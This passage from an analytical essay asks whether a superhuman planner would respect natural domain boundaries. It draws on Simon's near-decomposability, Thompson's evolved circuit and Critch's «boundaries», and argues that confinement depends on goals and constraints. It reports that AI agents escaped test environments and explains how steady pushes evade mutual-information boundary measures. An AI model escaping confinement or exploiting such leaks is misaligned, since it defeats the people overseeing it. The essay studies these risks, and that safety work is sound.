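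The two sets of variables are different, but one determines the other. Anyone can work out the ellipse from either an early or a late stretch of the orbit, so the ellipse satisfies redundancy. The planet's position and velocity at a moment in between account for everything the two stretches have in common, so they satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore implies that position and velocity determine the ellipse, as they do in Newtonian mechanics. But the network with the short memory did not represent the ellipse in a form as easy to read off. Learners can therefore represent quite different things even when the theorem guarantees a translation from one's variables to the other's.

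Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be predictable from a network's internal numbers, and that predicting one of them does not prove that the network uses it.

### Belief states

The clearest case of networks finding the variables that theory predicts comes from artificial data. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer predicts best by estimating the probability of each hidden state and updating the estimates after every symbol. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. They contain everything in the past symbols that helps to predict future ones, so the belief state serves the same purpose as a causal state.

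In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state. Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states of this process form an intricate fractal. When the researchers projected the network's internal numbers onto a suitable plane, they found a close copy of the fractal. Networks that reproduced the fractal more accurately also made better predictions.

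In this process, different belief states always give different probabilities for the next symbol, so a network has to tell them apart to predict even the next symbol. The fractal is therefore not evidence that the transformer avoids the short-sighted kind of grouping that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which have a very different design and read symbols one at a time, represent the same geometry, so a shared design can't explain the agreement.

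Shared data could still explain why both kinds of network found the same variables, since they learned from the same sort of process. That is less of a problem here, because the mathematics specifies the right variables in advance and people did not label the data with them. But the process has only three hidden states, and a network can come close to predicting it perfectly. Learners in a world too complicated to predict that well have to leave something out, and these experiments give no reason to think they would all leave out the same things.

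### Learned weather models

Weather models work at a scale where physicists already have good large-scale variables. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the weather without being given the equations of motion for air. It learned from 39 years of weather data. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago, and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast. In its developers' tests, it did better than a leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

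GraphCast's success is good evidence that temperature, wind, pressure and humidity help predict their own future values, and that a learner can use them to make predictions without being given the physical laws or the positions of the molecules. It is poor evidence that a learner would choose those variables itself, because people chose them and recorded past weather in terms of them. Meteorologists also fill the gaps between observations with a conventional weather model, so the equations of motion had already shaped the records. A more direct test would be to give several different networks only the positions and velocities of the molecules in a simulated gas, train them on different tasks, and check whether all of them came to represent temperature and pressure.

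## Which domain boundaries a superhuman planner would respect

GraphCast forecasts the weather without using share prices, and most investors ignore the humidity over Iceland. Both rely on a domain boundary, a division of the world that lets those working on one side mostly ignore what happens on the other. Predictions about gliders in the Game of Life hold only if nothing encroaches on them, and a domain boundary is a reason to expect that nothing will.

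People learn where these boundaries are mostly from situations in which nobody is trying to cross them. A planner, any system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, can try to cross them. A planner far more capable than people might divide the world differently, or it might divide the world as people do and still act across the boundaries.

Philosophers disagree about whether boundaries belong to the world or only to the way minds organise it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A domain boundary is a regularity in how strongly things affect one another, and doesn't have to be a surface like the edge of a table. The tests for real patterns therefore help with this dispute, because we can ask whether a domain boundary compresses a description of the world and supports prediction.

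### Near-decomposability

The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

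*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) gives the general result that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, while in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature.

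A building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each is enough to show why. At every tick, each cubicle moves a quarter of the way towards the temperature of the other cubicle in its room. It also moves 0.005 of the way towards the temperature of the matching cubicle across the wall. For the first cubicle in room A, this gives

$$a_1(t+1) = a_1 + 0.25\,(a_2 - a_1) + 0.005\,(b_1 - a_1)$$

The temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room roughly halves at every tick. Heat exchanged within a room doesn't change that room's average, and the gap between the two rooms' averages shrinks by only 1 per cent per tick. If room A starts with cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and room B with cubicles at 12 and 10, then after one tick the differences within the rooms fall from 10 and 2 degrees to about 5 and 1, while the gap between the averages falls from 14 degrees to 13.86.

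| Tick | Difference between the cubicles in A | Difference between the room averages | Error in A's average for someone who ignores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | Less than 0.01 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| 300 | Practically zero | 0.7 | 6.7 |

After ten ticks, one thermometer per room is enough. The wall makes the other room's details irrelevant, but the room itself still matters in the long run. Someone who ignores room B altogether does well for ten ticks but badly over 300. The room averages here have exactly closed macro-dynamics because the cubicles touch so symmetrically. In most nearly decomposable systems, the dynamics of the aggregates are only approximately closed, and only after each part has settled down internally.

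Boundaries of this kind do well on Dennett's test because they shorten the description. A system of 1,000 variables that all affect one another needs a million coefficients. If the variables fall into ten equal groups that interact only through one aggregate each, it needs only 100,000 coefficients within the groups and 90 between them, about a tenth as many. According to Simon's "empty world hypothesis", most things have strong links to only a few others, so a good description can leave out the missing links.

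Whether a boundary exists also depends on the time scale, as Ladyman and Ross would expect. The wall between the rooms matters for a forecast of the next few hours but makes little difference to one for next month. It also depends on how strong a coupling we are willing to ignore, though sometimes the exact threshold doesn't matter. Simon gives typical energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole for covalent bonds and about 10 for hydrogen bonds. In a substance held together only by these two kinds of bond, any threshold between 10 and 80 picks out the same molecules. Other systems may have no clean division. Simon notes that household consumption is strongly linked to most industries, so an economist can't treat it as another nearly separate part of the economy.

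Simon also offered an explanation of why so much of the world is nearly decomposable. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, which makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes only about 44 of every million attempts. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and then combines them, so an interruption undoes only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. If complex things in nature also arise from simpler ones, the complex things that have had time to evolve are those made of stable parts.

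But Simon saw another possible explanation, which was that complex systems without such a structure might exist and go largely unnoticed because understanding them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He did not settle how much each explanation contributes, though he thought the evolutionary one was "at least half the truth". The explanation based on human limits matters here because a superhuman planner would have more memory and do more calculation.

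### Three meanings of "respect"

The prediction that a planner will respect a boundary could mean that the boundary allows a shorter description of the world, whatever the planner does (compression), that the planner's own model contains the boundary (use), or that the effects of the planner's actions stay on one side of it (confinement). Compression does not imply use, and use does not imply confinement, though both inferences are easy to make.

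A planner may not use a shorter description if it has the resources to do without it. The networks that learned to apply rule 54 cell by cell no longer seemed to need its moving structures, though those structures still summarised the rows just as well. Likewise, a planner could calculate the temperature of each of the four cubicles separately and never represent a room.

A planner that uses a boundary in its reasoning may still cross it, because a model of the boundary also helps with crossing, just as a smuggler needs to know where the border is. A planner can also stay inside a boundary it doesn't use in its reasoning, as a goldfish stays in its bowl without any concept of the bowl.

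A simple calculation shows how large the difference between use and confinement can be. Suppose a slow quantity in one part of the world receives 0.01 of any push from another part. At each of 100 time steps, something on the far side pushes with a strength of 1. If the direction is random each time, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical total effect is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$$

If a planner pushes in the same direction every time, nothing cancels, and the effect is

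$$0.01 \times 100 = 1$$

A boundary that works very well for prediction can still be easy for a planner to cross. A predictor who has only seen random pushes can ignore the leak and usually be wrong by only about 0.1. By pushing steadily in one direction, a planner can use the same leak to move the quantity ten times as far without pushing any harder. The advantage of steady pushing is the square root of the number of steps, so over 10,000 steps it would be a factor of 100.

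The calculation assumes that the slow quantity keeps whatever it receives. Many things drift back towards their usual state, and this drift protects them.

| What the quantity does at each step | Typical effect of 100 random pushes | Effect of 100 steady pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loses 1 per cent of its displacement | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Loses half of its displacement | 0.012 | 0.02 |

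In the bottom row, the planner gains almost nothing by pushing for longer. It would have to push 50 times as hard to move the quantity by 1. Weak coupling therefore protects a quantity better when something also restores it, as a thermostat restores the temperature of a room. A predictor watching only random pushes would see fairly small effects in all three cases, and might not realise how differently they would respond to a planner.

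### A circuit that crossed its designers' boundaries

In an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex, a search process used couplings that engineers normally ignore. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he configured a chip with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by selection and random variation. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and send signals to its four neighbours. He used a 10 × 10 corner, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they were connected.

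The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

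The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. At the start, no circuit could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best one looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

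To find the parts that mattered, Thompson then traced every connection back from the output and found that only about half the cells and wires had any path to it. Next, he fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 working cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. In one case the damage was severe, even though no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

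Digital circuit designers treat two cells with no wire between them as separate domains. This boundary is real by any reasonable test, because it lets engineers predict the behaviour of enormous chips without considering the electromagnetic field around every transistor. The genetic algorithm had no model of the chip, so it had no boundaries to ignore and kept whatever worked. The division of voltages into 0 and 1 probably didn't hold either. Earlier generations produced strange continuous waveforms, and Thompson concluded that the cells were acting as amplifiers with a continuous range of voltages rather than as logic gates.

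The circuit evolved without a modular structure, but this doesn't contradict Simon's argument, which depends on unfinished assemblies falling apart. Thompson's algorithm never built anything in stages. Every string was a complete configuration that the chip could run, so stable groups of cells had no particular advantage.

The circuit's unusual design made it sensitive to its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. But another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

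A genetic algorithm is not a planner, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the concepts a planner would use. It shows that a search can exploit a coupling without understanding it, given enough trials on the real system. A planner limited to a standard model of the chip would never have found the circuit, because the model leaves out the couplings that made the circuit work.

### The case that efficient planners keep boundaries

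Simon's example of a safe suggests that even a superhuman planner would have to divide up its problems. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, half of $100^{10}$ attempts, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the safecracker can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 attempts for each, or 500 in all.

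More computing power is no substitute for this saving. A planner that could test combinations a billion times faster could handle only four or five more silent dials in the same time. The number of combinations grows this way whenever a plan involves many choices that all affect one another. If ten projects each have 100 options, there are $100^{10}$ joint plans, but only 1,000 options to consider if the projects are independent. No plausible increase in resources makes it sensible to plan everything jointly, so an efficient planner will look for nearly independent parts. In a nearly decomposable world, those parts should often be the ones people have already found.

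Engineers already work this way. Thompson explains that designing his circuit on paper would have required equations for the interactions among all its pieces of metal, oxide and silicon. Designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and doing the same at higher levels. Boundaries also make a design easier to use elsewhere. A circuit that depends only on its wiring should work on any chip of the same type, but Thompson's circuit worked less well even in another corner of the same chip. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Selection would then favour circuits that depended less on the peculiarities of any one chip, though they might still use couplings that all the chips share.

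This argument about use is strong and probably holds for the great majority of boundaries, but it doesn't show that a planner will keep every one. A planner can treat two domains as separate by default and add a single exception, as Dennett did when he described a frame as bar code except for certain dots. Adding one coefficient to a model takes few resources, even if adding all of them would take many. If that coefficient helps the planner achieve a goal, efficiency is a reason to include it.

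A safe's lock is supposed to reveal nothing about its inside until every dial is right, but the click of a correctly set dial leaks information across that boundary. The safecracker can exploit the independence of the dials only because of this leak. An efficient planner therefore ignores most couplings and finds the few that help a great deal.

### The case that stronger planners find more couplings

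One predictor may find a useful pattern in what another treats as noise, as Dennett's gamblers Jones and Brown illustrate. The noise that seems to separate two domains may also contain such a pattern, and a predictor may need only more data to notice it.

Suppose the slow quantity also has random movements of its own, with a typical size of 0.1 per step. Over 100 steps these add up to about 1. The random pushes from the other side increase the typical total only from 1 to 1.005, so a forecaster who leaves them out loses almost nothing. Knowing each push would save about

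$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{0.01^2}{0.1^2}\right) \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}$$

per step, or about 0.7 bits over the 100 steps. By a common rule in minimum description length, stating a coefficient costs half the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations, which here is about 3 bits. The shortest description therefore leaves out the leak. But with a record of 1,000 steps, the saving is about 7 bits and the cost about 5, so the shortest description includes it. Two predictors can follow the same rule correctly and disagree about whether the domains are separate, because one has ten times as much data.

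The world is the same in both cases, and the boundary is useful to both predictors, but the one with more data knows that some couplings cross it. A coupling too weak to matter for prediction can matter a great deal for planning, so a superhuman planner could gain an advantage from couplings that people had good statistical reasons to leave out of their models. Simon worried that people overlook systems that don't divide into parts they can understand. If they do, the boundaries in human science also partly reflect where human understanding works best.

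This argument has limits, some of which apply to any physically possible planner. A planner can use a weak coupling only if it can predict which way its actions will push things. In a gas, displacing one molecule soon affects all the others, but no planner could measure the gas well enough to choose the resulting arrangement. By contrast, heating one room reliably warms the next, and a planner can predict this without knowing about any single molecule. The weak couplings that help a planner are therefore the regular ones. Because they are regular, people with enough data have some chance of finding them too.

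Even a regular coupling can be useless if something restores the quantity it affects, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. The argument is therefore most convincing for slow quantities that nothing regulates, and least convincing for those that drift back quickly or that another system holds in place.

### The case that confinement depends on goals and constraints

Suppose three planners share one correct model of the slow quantity, including the leak. The first aims to raise the quantity, so it pushes steadily and moves it by 1 over 100 steps. The second has goals only on its own side of the boundary, where it runs a machine that happens to push steadily in one direction. This also moves the quantity by 1, though the change plays no part in its plan. The third has a rule against moving the quantity by more than 0.2, so it either stops after 20 steps or alternates the direction of its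 pushes, which keeps the effect to 0.01 or less.

All three planners have the same concepts, but only the one with the constraint stays within limits. This is the best argument that confinement depends on what a planner is trying to do and what it is forbidden or unable to do. The argument would hold even if natural latents ensured that every capable planner had variables that could be translated into people's. The example also shows that a planner can have a large effect across a boundary through steady activity, even if it is indifferent to what is on the other side.

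In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their AI agents had got out of test environments, according to a Bloomberg report that the Greek news site Newpost (2026) summarised. People build test environments to confine software, whereas a natural boundary exists because two parts of nature hardly affect each other. The disclosures therefore cannot show whether capable planners would recognise natural boundaries, or whether the agents divided up the world differently from people.

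Concepts still matter for confinement in one respect, because a planner can deliberately avoid an effect only if its model includes the coupling that produces it. If the planner with the rule had left out the leak, it would have run its machine for all 100 steps and broken the rule without noticing. Stronger planners find more couplings, which makes a constrained planner safer but makes an unconstrained one more effective and harder to confine.

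An external limit can also constrain a planner. A planner that cannot push harder than 0.1 can move the slow quantity by at most 0.1 in 100 steps, regardless of its goals or knowledge. How well this confines the planner depends on the limit, and whoever sets the limit also has to know about the coupling, because someone who thought the two domains were completely separate would see no reason to limit the pushes.

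### Critch's boundaries

If confinement depends on constraints, somebody has to specify which boundaries the constraints should protect. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a definition meant not to depend on anyone's preferences. *«Boundaries», Part 1* presents boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* makes it precise. His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

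Critch divides the state of the world into four components. The viscera $V$ are the inside of a living system, and the environment $E$ is everything outside it. Between them lie the active boundary $A$, through which the system acts, and the passive boundary $P$, through which it perceives. All influence between inside and outside should pass through $A$ or $P$. Critch measures how far the inward direction departs from this by what he calls infiltration:

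$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing provides about another, and $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for different times, for instance by averaging. Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the system's next internal state and action, beyond what the system's present state and perceptions provide. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure of information leaking out. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two other sets in this way a Markov blanket, and Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket.

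His definition also requires the system to make decisions that maintain the boundary. A cell meets this condition and a room doesn't, because a cell repairs its membrane and pumps out much of what leaks in, while a wall does nothing about the heat passing through it. Many boundaries of living systems should therefore behave more like the bottom row of the earlier table than the top one, at least until a planner disturbs the system more than it can correct.

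Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Each opens its boundary through its own decision-making process, so neither violates the other's. A planner that respected boundaries in this way could still have large effects on people if they had decided to let it. This standard is looser than confinement, but closer to what most people would want from a planner meant to help them.

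Mutual information can miss a planner's effect when the planner always acts the same way. In the push example, random pushes provide about 0.007 bits per step, so infiltration is small but not zero. If the planner instead pushes with a constant strength of 1 in every history under consideration, the pushes add nothing to infiltration, because a quantity that never varies provides no information about anything else. Yet these pushes move the slow quantity ten times as far as random pushes typically would. To detect the effect, we would have to compare what happens with what would have happened without the pushes. Critch draws his boundaries with causal diagrams, which are suited to that kind of comparison, so the idea could probably still work with a different measure.

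Another difficulty is that living things move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports that Demski doubts Markov blankets can handle this. If the variables describe small regions of space and time, a Markov blanket is a set of those regions, which doesn't easily follow a creature that could go one way or another. The same problem applies to the glider, which remains one glider as it moves from cell to cell. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Demski argued that attempts to represent agents' boundaries this way were doomed, but he later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

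A planner would also have to find the boundaries before it could respect them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests causal discovery, a family of methods for working out which variables influence which. It reports that a researcher in the field thought this might be possible in the real world, which is weak evidence. The weakest couplings would be the hardest to discover, and they are the ones a planner can exploit or disturb without people expecting it.

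Critch suggests that a planner might want to respect boundaries because doing so may be a norm that living systems tend to settle on when they have to get along. Anyone can in principle observe causes and measure information, whereas preferences are private and vary from one creature to another. Many parties can therefore recognise and agree on boundaries without having much else in common. Critch calls this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

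The suggestion is plausible for parties that need one another, such as cells in a colony or neighbours who share a fence. But a superhuman planner might need very little from people, in which case an agreement to respect each other's boundaries would mainly benefit people. Such a planner could recognise every boundary that Critch describes and still have no reason to respect any of them, unless its goals or limits imposed by others gave it one.
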